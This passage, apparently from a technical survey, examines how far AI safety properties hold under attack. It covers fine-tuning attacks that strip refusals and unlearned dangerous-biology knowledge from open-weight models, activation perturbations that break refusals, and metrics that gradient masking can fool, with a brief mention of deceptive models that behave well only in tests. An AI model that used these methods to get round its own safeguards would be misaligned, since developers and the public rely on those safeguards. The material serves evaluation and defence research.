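ARC has since turned to a more general question, which is whether understanding a network's structure can always replace sampling. Its matching sampling principle, set out in *Competing with sampling*, is a conjecture that it can. For every network design, there should be an estimator G that predicts the network's average output at least as accurately as N random samples would, in about the time it takes to run the network N times:

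$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\left(G(\theta,\pi,c) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right)^2\right] \le \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}_c\left[\mathrm{Var}_x\,M_\theta(c,x)\right]$$

Here θ is the network's weights, x is a random input, and π is an explanation of the network's structure that is at most a constant factor longer than the weights. The context c is a second random input, which prevents the explanation from simply containing the answer.

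The estimator must also be "mechanistic". ARC hasn't formally defined this term, but it roughly means that the estimator can't assume untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network takes 20 yes-or-no inputs, and a rough analysis predicts an average output of 0. If the network returns 1 on each of 100 random inputs, a sampler would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would change its prediction only for those 100 of the roughly one million possible inputs, giving an average of about 0.0001, unless the explanation showed why the others should also return 1. This strictness helps with a deceptive model, whose good behaviour in tests is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

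For rare failures, matching sampling is a very low standard. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that a guess of zero is extremely accurate in absolute terms. If the failure probability is one in a billion, a million samples give an average squared error of about 10⁻¹⁵, while always guessing zero is useless but gives an error of 10⁻¹⁸, which is 1,000 times smaller. ARC hopes that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they have so much structure to exploit, but the principle doesn't guarantee this.

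An explanation is also useless if nobody can find it, so ARC proposes a stronger version in which a second program tracks training and builds the explanation along the way, in about the time training takes. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains why the finished weights may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond what it does with each input. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, no efficient analysis of them could reveal more than running the network would.

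### Results on random networks

The clearest success so far is on untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The weights were random and the inputs followed a bell curve.

The method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates an approximate distribution for each layer in turn, without running the network on any inputs. It describes each distribution by its cumulants. The first cumulants are the averages, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure departures from a bell curve. These departures matter most for rare events. A variable that follows a standard bell curve exceeds 3 with probability 0.135%. A slight skew, with a third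 cumulant of 0.1, raises this to about 0.194%, an increase of more than 40%.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small error, their best method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but their experiments mostly used ReLU. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation.

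For 205 random networks, they also estimated how often an internal value would exceed 3. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples take, their method had a relative error under 30% for probabilities of around one in 570,000. Sampling with the same computation would almost always estimate these probabilities as zero. The method beat all the alternatives they tried for probabilities down to almost one in 57 million. Unlike quadratic logit decomposition, it estimated these probabilities without recombining any samples.

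The advantage shrinks in deeper networks. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked cumulants up to the fourth order did worse than sampling. The comparison counts arithmetic operations rather than running time, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says the current software is often slower than sampling.

Trained networks are much harder to analyse this way. The method works on wide random networks because their activations stay close to a bell curve, so a few cumulants describe them well. Training can make particular higher-order patterns important, and there are far too many such patterns to track them all. ARC thinks an explanation built during training could identify the ones that matter, but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says the researchers don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this. ARC also has no worked-out method for real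 prompts, whose distribution nobody can write down. In 2026 it launched a public contest to improve the estimates for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, calls the same task for trained networks "remarkably hard".

ARC's programme relies on two bets, which Christiano, who leads ARC, describes in *Returning to ARC* (2026). The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, and Christiano gives this less than even odds. Christiano puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and says that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance the researchers will know within six to twelve months.

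## Measuring how much fine-tuning a safeguard withstands

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can continue its training, so an attacker is no longer limited to changing prompts. The margin is then the least fine-tuning that makes the property fail. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, define resistance as the number of training steps needed to turn a model to a harmful purpose without degrading its original performance. In symbols,

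$$m = \min\{k : H(a(\theta)) \ge h \ \text{ and } \ U(a(\theta)) \ge (1-c)\,U(\theta) \ \text{ for some } a \in A_k\}$$

Here A_k is the set of ways to fine-tune for up to k steps, and a(θ) is the model produced by applying one of them, a, to the weights θ. H measures harmfulness, h is the score that counts as a failure, U measures capability, and c is the share of capability the attacker can tolerate losing. As with prompts, a successful attack gives an upper bound on the margin, but a failed attack doesn't give a lower bound.

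### Why the units disagree

The two-number filter from the first section has weights 3 and 4 and an offset of −5, and it gives the request (3, 4) a score of 20. Suppose someone trains the filter to lower that score. Each step moves the weights and offset by the learning rate times (3, 4, 1), which lowers the score by 26 times the learning rate. The filter lets the request through after 8 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 and after 77 steps at 0.01, although the weights and offset move a distance of about 4 in both cases.

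Rosati and colleagues found the same effect in Llama-3.1-8B. They took versions that other researchers' methods had made unable to answer questions about dangerous biology, then counted how many training steps each needed to answer about 60% correctly again.

| Safeguard | Learning rate 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RepNoise | Not reached in 510 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
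| TAR | Not reached in 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |

A tester who tried only the lowest rate could have reported that TAR withstands more than 510 steps, nearly eight times the true upper bound. Rosati and colleagues also link the number of steps to the curvature of the loss. A developer can change this curvature without changing the model's answers.

The number of steps also depends on how many examples the software processes at once. In one of Che and colleagues' attacks, 64 short texts made up a single step. In another, the software went through 64 texts twice in groups of eight, which took 16 steps. Counting examples avoids this problem but ignores their length and how often the attacker reuses them. Compute comes closest to measuring the resources an attacker needs, although it leaves out the work of collecting data and finding settings that work. A tester should therefore report the amount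 of fine-tuning in all of these units, along with the learning rate.

### Why a result holds only for the attacks tried

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, which trains a model to stay safe after simulated fine-tuning attacks. The paper tests PATCHER on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, attacked using three different sets of harmful examples. The attack success rate on AdvBench was 18% after the first set, 37% after the second and 71% after the third. For a model given ordinary fine-tuning instead of PATCHER, the rates were 56%, 70% and 76%.

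The abstract reports that PATCHER cut attack success by 67.5%, 53.4% and 54.8% on three benchmarks. All three figures come from the first set of harmful examples. With the third set, the cut on AdvBench was about 6%. An attacker can choose the examples, so the margin depends on the worst result across the sets.

Measured safety also depends on smaller choices. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared 150 fine-tuned checkpoints and found that the random seed, the sampling temperature and the number of passes through the data all affected it, often substantially.

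Outside testers usually find that a defence withstands much less fine-tuning than its inventors report. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review led by Stephen Casper on this point. Papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but in tests by other researchers the best defences lasted only several hundred.

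### TamperBench as a procedure

TamperBench searches separately for the most damaging settings of each attack on each model. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had added defences. Of the nine attacks they used, two fine-tune the model on harmless data, six fine-tune it on harmful data, and one alters the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing its weights.

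For each pair of model and attack, a program tried 40 combinations of settings, such as learning rates, for a total of 7,560 trials. After each trial, a judge scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were. The model also answered 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Hossain and colleagues reported the highest harmfulness score among the trials that lowered the exam score by no more than 10% of its starting value, so a model that started at 45% could fall to 40.5%.

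Every model's worst-case harmfulness score was above 0.74. The most damaging attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model to comply with a particular style of jailbreak. One version produced the highest score on 14 of the 21 models. In a smaller test of two larger models, fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples raised the score to 0.86 for the 32-billion-parameter model and 0.93 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

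Whether a defence seemed to work depended on the strength of the attack. Hossain and colleagues also ran a weakened attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. Adjusting the settings of a defence called Booster to resist this attack lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every configuration they tried scored at least 0.82.

### Why the test caps lost capability

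Without a cap, the search can pick a model too damaged to be useful. When Hossain and colleagues removed the cap, the most harmful-looking version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on the exam, down from 59%. It complied with dangerous requests, but its answers were probably much less useful to an attacker.

The judge can also rate a model as dangerous when it is only broken. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on science questions with one-letter answers. Some models then gave one-letter answers to harmful requests too, and an automated judge rated many of these answers unsafe. Measured harmfulness tended to rise as the answers became less coherent. A capability test on the same model would show that something had gone wrong.

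Capping the drop in exam score at 10% reflects a judgement about how much lost ability attackers would accept. Raising the cap to 20% produced higher harmfulness scores, and someone who needs help with one task may not care if the model gets worse at history. The exam is still a fair guide to general damage. When the exam score fell by at least 10%, scores on each of four other ability tests also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases.

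The cap also does not account for damage done by the defence itself, because it compares the tampered model with the defended one. The public TAR model's worst-case harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than that of the same model without a defence, the clearest improvement among the five defended models. But TAR had already cut the exam score from about 45% to 18% before any attack. A tester therefore needs a separate limit on how much capability the defence may remove.

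### Suppressed knowledge and missing knowledge

Fine-tuning can quickly bring back knowledge that a safeguard has only suppressed. Che and colleagues tested eight methods meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget dangerous biology. In one attack, they trained each model for a single step on 64 texts about harmless biology. This raised the score on dangerous biology by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. One step on harmless texts could hardly have taught the models that much, so the knowledge must still have been in their weights.

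In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning about biological threats by filtering their training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using a keyword list to flag documents that might concern such threats. In one version of the filter they removed every flagged document, about 8% to 9% of the total. In another they used a classifier to keep some of them in the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training and caused no visible loss of other abilities.

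They then fine-tuned the filtered models on papers about the missing topics for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The models still knew much less about these topics than the unfiltered model, and they withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. Each step used about 33,000 tokens, roughly the most that Che and colleagues' single-step attack could have used, so smaller steps do not explain the difference between one step and 10,000.

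O'Brien and colleagues also revised the test used to judge the model. On the original multiple-choice version, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, while guessing at random would score 25%. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options.

This is the strongest published result of its kind, but 10,000 steps is a small attack. It took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost about $100 if each chip rents for $3 an hour. It also used only one learning rate, and its 305 million tokens were less than 0.1% of the model's training data. A richer attacker could train for much longer on much more text, and nobody has shown how much training it would take to break the safeguard.

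An attacker may not need to restore the filtered knowledge. The filtered models could answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, as it would if the model could search the web. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented this. But no combination of safeguards tested withstood an attack that fine-tuned the model and then included the passage in the prompt.

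Filtering also works better for some properties than others. A model can't recall facts it never learned, but refusal is a behaviour that developers add on top of what the model knows. Removing documents about viruses would do little to stop someone from training the model to help with fraud.

### Measuring what happens after the safeguard fails

If a few steps of fine-tuning can remove refusals, a developer may learn more by assuming their removal and measuring what the model can then do. OpenAI did this before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes these tests, which assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but unable to build such a model from scratch.

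They fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, with the same training software OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. First they rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving its other abilities. They then trained two versions to be as capable as possible, one in biology, with access to a web browser, and one in hacking, using 264 practice challenges.

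The comparison was with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below the "High" capability level in its risk framework. In biology, "High" means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. The two scored about the same on tests by SecureBio, an outside nonprofit. The version fine-tuned for hacking scored below o3 and, without hints, solved none of the exercises that simulated attacks on a whole network.

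According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in either area. OpenAI also found that another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues say these findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

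The failure to reach "High" doesn't rule out that a stronger attack could. Wallace and colleagues say a better attacker might have collected more data, built better tools around the model or restored the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. On the other hand, they didn't fine-tune the rival open models, which makes gpt-oss look like a larger advance than it was. They also warn about relying on comparisons with existing models, because a series of releases could each add a little and together reach a dangerous level.

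### Tampering as a stress test for closed models

Users can't change a closed model's weights unless the company offers fine-tuning or someone steals the weights. Che and colleagues propose tampering with such models anyway, to learn about prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet. They compare this to designing a building to bear several times its likely load.

To test the idea, they made 65 models using the eight forgetting methods, saving several versions of each at different stages. They attacked them with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, and treated the prompt attacks as stand-ins for future attacks. The table gives the share of questions about dangerous biology that the best version from each method answered correctly. It leaves out two methods that badly damaged the model's ability to write. The original model scored 70%.

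| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU + LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% |

The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. It also did at least as well on 60 models as a separate prompt attack that AISI had kept secret from most of the team. Fine-tuning therefore gives a conservative estimate, because it makes a model look more vulnerable to prompts than it is. The claim in the paper's introduction that the attacks "over-estimate a model's robustness" is backwards. The estimate is not a guaranteed ceiling on how well prompt attacks can do, since the secret attack beat fine-tuning on five models.

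A cautious estimate can still rank models poorly. In the table, RR is the safest method against prompts but the second worst against tampering. Milder kinds of tampering, such as pruning (deleting some of a model's weights) and fine-tuning on harmless text, were better predictors. Their success rates rose and fell with those of the secret attack, though the correlations were weaker than for the other prompt attacks.

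Che and colleagues also used the results of four other attacks to predict how well the strongest prompt attack would work on a model. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks. This gain is modest, and including tampering did not improve predictions of the average prompt attack. Che and colleagues think tampering could help more in practice, because a new prompt attack might be less similar to the ones they tested than those were to each other.

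The evidence is weaker for refusals. Che and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine models, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests, and found no clear correlation between tampering and the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning did better than those attacks on all but one model, but usually no better than Cascade, a commercial attack that works over several turns of conversation. A developer who treated the fine-tuning result as the worst case for refusals could therefore have underestimated the risk from a skilled attacker with no access to the weights.

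### When a pessimistic test stops being useful

A test that every model fails can't help a developer choose between them. In TamperBench, all the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90. Even if these scores were reliable ceilings for prompt attacks, the developer could conclude only that no prompt attack should score above about 0.9, which could be true whether prompts break the model easily or almost never.

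Passing such a test would still be strong evidence, so the test is worth running on a safeguard that has some chance of passing, such as filtering the training data. Ordinary refusal training is almost certain to fail.

One remedy is to reduce the amount of tampering until the models' results differ. A tester could fine-tune each model for one step, then two, four, eight and so on, and record when it first fails, instead of measuring harmfulness only after a fixed attack. Two models that both score 0.88 after 64 steps might have first failed at very different steps. The tester would then need to check whether the models that fail early are also the ones that known prompt attacks break most easily.

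A mild attack may do less damage than the best prompt attack, so it can underestimate how badly a safeguard could fail. A tester may therefore need a strong attack for a cautious estimate and a mild one for ranking models. For refusals, nobody yet knows which mild attack to use, because nine models are too few to show whether the results of any mild attack predict the damage prompts can do.

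## Predicting the breaking point from slopes and curvature

Fine-tuning a model until it fails takes a separate training run for every attack and every setting. A local estimate needs much less computation, usually a few gradient calculations, so a developer could repeat it on every new version of a model. The tester measures how quickly a score changes around the current input or weights, then calculates where the score would cross the failure threshold if it kept changing in the same way. The estimate may be wrong because the network can behave differently further from the starting point.

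### The logit gap and its slope

The simplest local estimate starts from a logit gap, such as the logit of a token that begins a refusal minus the logit of a token that begins a harmful answer. Dividing this gap by the size of its gradient estimates the distance at which the gap reaches zero. DeepFool repeats this calculation at each step. The estimate is exact for the two-number filter, but it can be badly wrong if the slope changes along the way. Suppose the gap is 2 − t − t² after a change of size t. It initially falls at a rate of 1, so the estimated distance is 2, but the gap reaches zero at t = 1.

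Words can't be changed by small fractions, so testers of language models usually apply the formula to activations instead. In October 2026, Hu, Wang and colleagues tested a version of it on Qwen3-32B, an open model, in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*. They rewrote each of 500 multiple-choice exam questions in six ways, for example by adding a red herring. The model answered 399 of the original questions correctly, but chose a wrong answer on 193 of the 2,394 rewrites of those questions.

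For each rewrite of a question, the linear method predicts how much the logit gap between the right answer and each wrong one will fall. It multiplies the change in activations halfway through the network by the slope of the gap. The predictions were evaluated by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, so guessing scores 0.5. The linear prediction scored 0.683. The logit gap on the original question alone scored 0.869, although it contains no information about the rewrite. The linear method also almost never predicted that the gap would close.

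This is a poor result for the linear method, which did worse even though it used the actual change in activations. But the test covered only one layer and one token position, and the failures were wrong exam answers rather than harmful responses. Hu and colleagues reject only this version of the method, not the use of slopes in general.

The best predictor tested combined the logit gap with the size of the activation change and how much that change grew between two later layers. It scored 0.953 on Qwen3-32B and 0.910 on Gemma 4 31B. However, computing it requires running the rewritten question through most of the network, so it can flag a rewrite that is about to fail but can't estimate the distance to a failure nobody has found. The layers were also chosen using the same questions it was scored on, which may have raised the scores.

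The direction of a change matters as well as its size, and the harmful direction can depend on details of the prompt. In a later experiment, Hu and colleagues listed the answer options in four different orders. Of the 32 rewrites that caused a failure, 28 did so in only one order and none did so in all four. A slope measured on one version of a prompt may therefore be a poor guide to another.

### Looking for the steepest slope

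The CLEVER score from the first section, introduced in 2018, was designed to account for changes in slope. The method measures the slope at many random points around an image, keeps the steepest from each batch, and uses extreme-value theory to estimate the steepest slope in the whole region. It then divides the logit gap by that estimate. If the estimate were exact, the result would be a certificate within that region, because the gap could not fall any faster, but if the estimate is too low, the result can be too large.

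Ian Goodfellow showed in the same year that gradient masking can make CLEVER greatly overestimate the distance to failure. Suppose the two-number filter rounds both inputs to whole numbers before computing its score. The score is then flat almost everywhere, so every sampled slope is zero and the estimated distance is infinite. But a change of just over 3.5 still gets the request through.

CLEVER's developers responded by using a smooth approximation of such steps when calculating slopes. This works only if the tester knows which step is hiding the slope. The critique mattered because CLEVER had seemed to avoid the weaknesses of attacks, but both methods could give misleading results on the same networks.

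Another option is to disturb a model's activations and measure how much less likely its original answer becomes. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) did this for 12 open models, one layer at a time. Random disturbances were often enough to break refusals. For 96 of 100 harmful requests, there was at least one layer where a disturbance made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct give a harmful answer. Disturbing the most vulnerable layer alone did so for 41 of them.

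Gu and colleagues call these changes small, but they scaled each one to have the same mean and spread as the activations they added it to, which makes it as long as the activation vector itself. The test therefore gives only a loose upper bound on the margin, and much smaller changes might also work.

### From curvature to a radius

Slopes are less useful for changes to a model's weights. Safety training lowers a safety loss, which rises as the desired answers become less likely. If training has reached a minimum, the slope of that loss is zero in every direction, and dividing by it would give an infinite distance to failure. The tester therefore needs the curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes as the weights move.

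For weights θ and a small change δ, the loss is

$$L(\theta+\delta) = L(\theta) + \nabla L(\theta)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta + \dots$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. At a minimum, the slope term is zero. If the largest curvature in any direction is λ, a change of length r can raise the quadratic term by at most λr²/2. Suppose the property fails when the loss reaches a threshold τ. Ignoring the later terms and setting L(θ) + λr²/2 equal to τ gives

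$$r = \sqrt{\frac{2\,(\tau - L(\theta))}{\lambda}}$$

The radius grows with the slack, τ − L(θ), and shrinks as the curvature rises. If the slack is 0.5 and the largest curvature is 100, the radius is 0.1.

In *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) use this formula to explain a training method that lowers the curvature. For Llama-3-8B, the largest curvature was 25.2 before safety training, 15.0 after a standard method and 6.2 after theirs. Lowering the curvature from 25.2 to 6.2 would double the radius if the slack stayed the same. They found that fewer than 0.5% of the model's neurons accounted for more than 80% of the worst-case rise in loss, so their method controls the curvature only for neurons linked to safety.

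They conclude that a larger radius implies "stronger safety guarantees", but the derivation doesn't support a guarantee because it assumes the slope is exactly zero and drops every term after the quadratic one. Their main experiments test answers to harmful prompts and don't check how far the weights can move before the model fails.

The formula can be far off even in a simple case. Suppose a model chooses between refusing and complying, and moving one weight by one unit lowers the logit gap between the two by one. The safety loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of refusal, and the property fails when that probability drops to 50%. The true distance to failure then equals the initial logit gap.

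| Chance of refusal | True distance | Curvature | Radius from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.0099 | 12 |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 0.0001 | 118 |

More confident refusals double the true distance to the breaking point but raise the estimate tenfold. The estimate rises more than the distance because softmax makes the loss very flat when one choice is almost certain. The curvature increases again as the weight moves, but the formula uses only the curvature at the starting weight. A model can therefore look much more robust by this measure simply because it is more confident.

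The formula would give a certificate if it included the starting slope and someone proved a limit on the curvature everywhere within the radius. In the example, the curvature never exceeds 0.25, which gives a valid lower bound of about 2.4 for the more confident model. For a large language model, the proof would have to cover every nearby setting of billions of weights. The bound would also depend on how the developer scaled the weights, because curvature can change without changing the model's answers, as Rosati and colleagues showed.

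### Random directions and the worst direction

Testers can avoid extrapolating by changing the weights and measuring how often attacks succeed. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes how other researchers did this in 2024 and found that an aligned model sits in a safety basin, a connected region of weights where the attack success rate stays low. Safety collapses abruptly at the edge of the basin.

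The VISAGE score summarises the size of the basin. The tester picks a random direction, moves the weights along it by random amounts within a fixed range, and records how far the attack success rate S stays below 100%:

$$\text{VISAGE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha \sim U(-a,a)}\left[100\% - S(\alpha)\right]$$

Here α is the distance moved and a is the limit. Bach and colleagues average the result over 100 random directions. They set the limit separately for each model, so a model with a higher score doesn't necessarily have a wider basin. Their formula also requires S to be below 100%. If this excludes points where every attack succeeds, a narrow basin with vertical walls could score as high as a wide one.

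A more basic problem is that random directions can miss almost all the danger. Suppose a model has a billion weights, and its safety loss has a curvature of 100 in ten directions and zero in all the others. If the slack is 0.5, the radius in the worst direction is 0.1, as before. A random direction is spread evenly over a billion dimensions, so on average only ten billionths of its squared length lies in the ten sensitive directions. The curvature along it is therefore about

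$$100 \times \frac{10}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.000001$$

and the radius is √(2 × 0.5 / 0.000001), or 1,000. The basin looks 10,000 times wider in a random direction than in the worst one.

Testing more random directions hardly helps, because the shortest radius among 100 of them would typically still be about 650. The formula is unlikely to hold that far, so a real basin could end much sooner. But a direct measurement like VISAGE would still miss the narrow directions.

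*Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar average, the expected rise in safety loss from adding random noise to every weight. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of about 0.03 per weight, and a total length of about 1,000, would use up the slack of 0.5. A model that passes this test could still have a failure at a distance of 0.1. Failing the test is much more informative, because it shows that even an undirected change is enough to break the aligned behaviour. Liu and colleagues report that light noise can weaken safety training.

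### Why harmless fine-tuning can bend towards danger

Researchers have repeatedly found that harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals. This is surprising because the large radius in random directions suggests that fine-tuning on an unrelated subject should be safe. It is not obvious why training on maths problems, for example, would move the weights in the few directions that control refusals. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on how the path of the weights curves during training.

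Their alignment instability condition has three parts. Safety must be sensitive to only a few directions in the weights, with high curvature in each. The first fine-tuning step must have almost no component in those directions. Finally, the curvature of the fine-tuning loss must turn later steps towards them. Training for a time t with very small steps moves the weights by

$$\theta(t)-\theta(0) = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g + O(t^3)$$

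where g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and ∇g is that loss's matrix of second derivatives. The first term misses the sensitive directions, but the second may not. Let γ be the size of (∇g)g in the sensitive directions, weighted by the square root of their safety curvature. The safety loss is quadratic in the distance moved, and the distance grows with t², so the loss rises by about

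$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\gamma^2 t^4}{8}$$

Under the fourth-power law, doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. If the first step had pointed into the sensitive directions, the damage would have grown only with the square of the training time, but it would have started earlier.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows how the fine-tuning path bends. Only b affects safety, with a safety curvature of 100. Both weights start at zero, and the fine-tuning loss is −a − ab. At first, only raising a lowers this loss, but as a grows, raising b lowers it too. After a short time t, a is about t and b is about t²/2, so the safety loss has risen by 50b², or about 12.5t⁴. This rise uses up a slack of 0.5 at t ≈ 0.45, when b reaches the worst-direction radius of 0.1. At half that time, it has used only a sixteenth of the slack, so a test then would show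 almost no damage.

Springer and colleagues call this degradation "structurally inevitable" under their condition, but their proof has a gap. It approximates the safety loss by its quadratic term, which leaves an error that can be as large as a multiple of t³. The predicted damage grows as t⁴, which is much smaller than t³ when t is small (100 times smaller at t = 0.01), so the error could cancel the damage.

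This can happen in the two-weight model. If the safety loss is 50(b − a²/2)² instead of 50b², its curvature at the start is the same and all three parts of the condition still hold. But the low-loss region is now a curved valley, and fine-tuning follows it almost exactly, so at t ≈ 0.45 the loss has risen by only about 0.001 instead of 0.5. The law therefore needs a further assumption about how the safety loss changes away from the starting point. It also assumes that the original model matches the ideal safe answers exactly, though Springer and colleagues show that a weaker assumption about the loss near the starting point is enough.

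Their experiments test parts of the explanation but not the fourth-power growth. They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, on seven datasets. They first estimated the safety curvature from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions accounted for most of it. Some concentration was unavoidable because a matrix built from one gradient per answer can have curvature in at most 100 directions.

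Springer and colleagues then calculated an overlap score for each fine-tuned model, which is high when the weights have moved in directions of high safety curvature. When they trained all the weights, the score mostly separated harmful datasets from harmless ones. The exception was a set of 100 ordinary instructions that other researchers had picked because fine-tuning on them breaks safety. Its overlap was no clearer than that of the harmless data. The score also didn't clearly track harm under LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk in advance, but calculating it requires the fine-tuned weights, and by then a tester could test the model directly.

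The damage also varied between models. After full fine-tuning on 100 maths problems, Qwen's average harmfulness rose from 1.24 to 3.42 on a scale of 1 to 5, while Llama's rose only from 1.11 to 1.38. The paper says that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but Llama scored 1.10 after LoRA training on the maths problems, slightly below its original score.

Measurements during training give mixed support for Springer and colleagues' theory. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tracked Qwen3-8B while it was fine-tuned on 5,000 harmless examples. The paper defined a danger direction as the change in weights produced by training on harmful answers, and measured how far the model moved along it. A safety score fell slowly from about 5 to 4, then dropped below 1. This fits a delayed collapse, but the model moved fastest along the danger direction at the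 start and slowed later, whereas the theory predicts movement that starts near zero and speeds up. The two papers define dangerous directions differently, so this result doesn't directly contradict the theory. However, a basin with a sharp edge would explain the collapse equally well.

### Limiting and predicting the damage

A developer can limit how far fine-tuning moves the weights. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, prove a bound for this case. If the weights stay within a distance ε of the aligned model, and the safety loss can't change faster than a rate K anywhere in that region, then

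$$L(\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}) \le L(\theta_{\text{aligned}}) + K\varepsilon$$

K is the loss's local Lipschitz constant, the same kind of quantity that CLEVER tries to estimate for inputs. In the example with a curvature of 100, the steepest slope within a distance of 0.1 is 10, so the bound on the rise in loss is 10 × 0.1 = 1, twice the actual maximum of 0.5. To guarantee a rise of no more than 0.5 with this bound, the developer would have to keep the weights within a distance of about 0.07.

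This bound includes the later terms that the curvature radius leaves out, so a proven value of K would make it a certificate for the safety loss. But the theorem only assumes that K exists. Estimating K by sampling slopes would have the same problem as CLEVER, since random samples may miss the direction with the steepest slope. In experiments, Chen and colleagues found that a tighter limit on the weights preserved more of the original behaviour but left less room to learn the new task. They measured the original behaviour by performance on a general set of instructions, so the tests don't measure how well the limit protects refusals.

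Developers can also try to remove the most damaging training examples. Wang and colleagues score each example by how one training step on it would change the weights. The score is higher if that change points more towards the danger direction than towards a safety direction, which they find by training on preferred safe answers. They normalise the size of the change because short answers otherwise tend to score higher, even when they do no more damage. The score is a first-order estimate at the starting weights, so it may become less accurate as training changes them.

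Bach and colleagues use only the size of each example's gradient. They fine-tuned two models on 3,000 examples from a harmless set of 15,000, choosing those with the largest gradients, those with gradients closest to the median size, or a random sample.

| Training examples | Qwen2.5-7B: VISAGE | Qwen2.5-7B: attack success | Llama-3.1-8B: VISAGE | Llama-3.1-8B: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
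| None | 78.5 | 2.1% | 67.7 | 3.2% |
| Median gradients | 65.5 | 5.8% | 59.3 | 4.9% |
| Random | 57.0 | 12.7% | 52.8 | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 48.8 | 18.4% | 48.9 | 15.1% |

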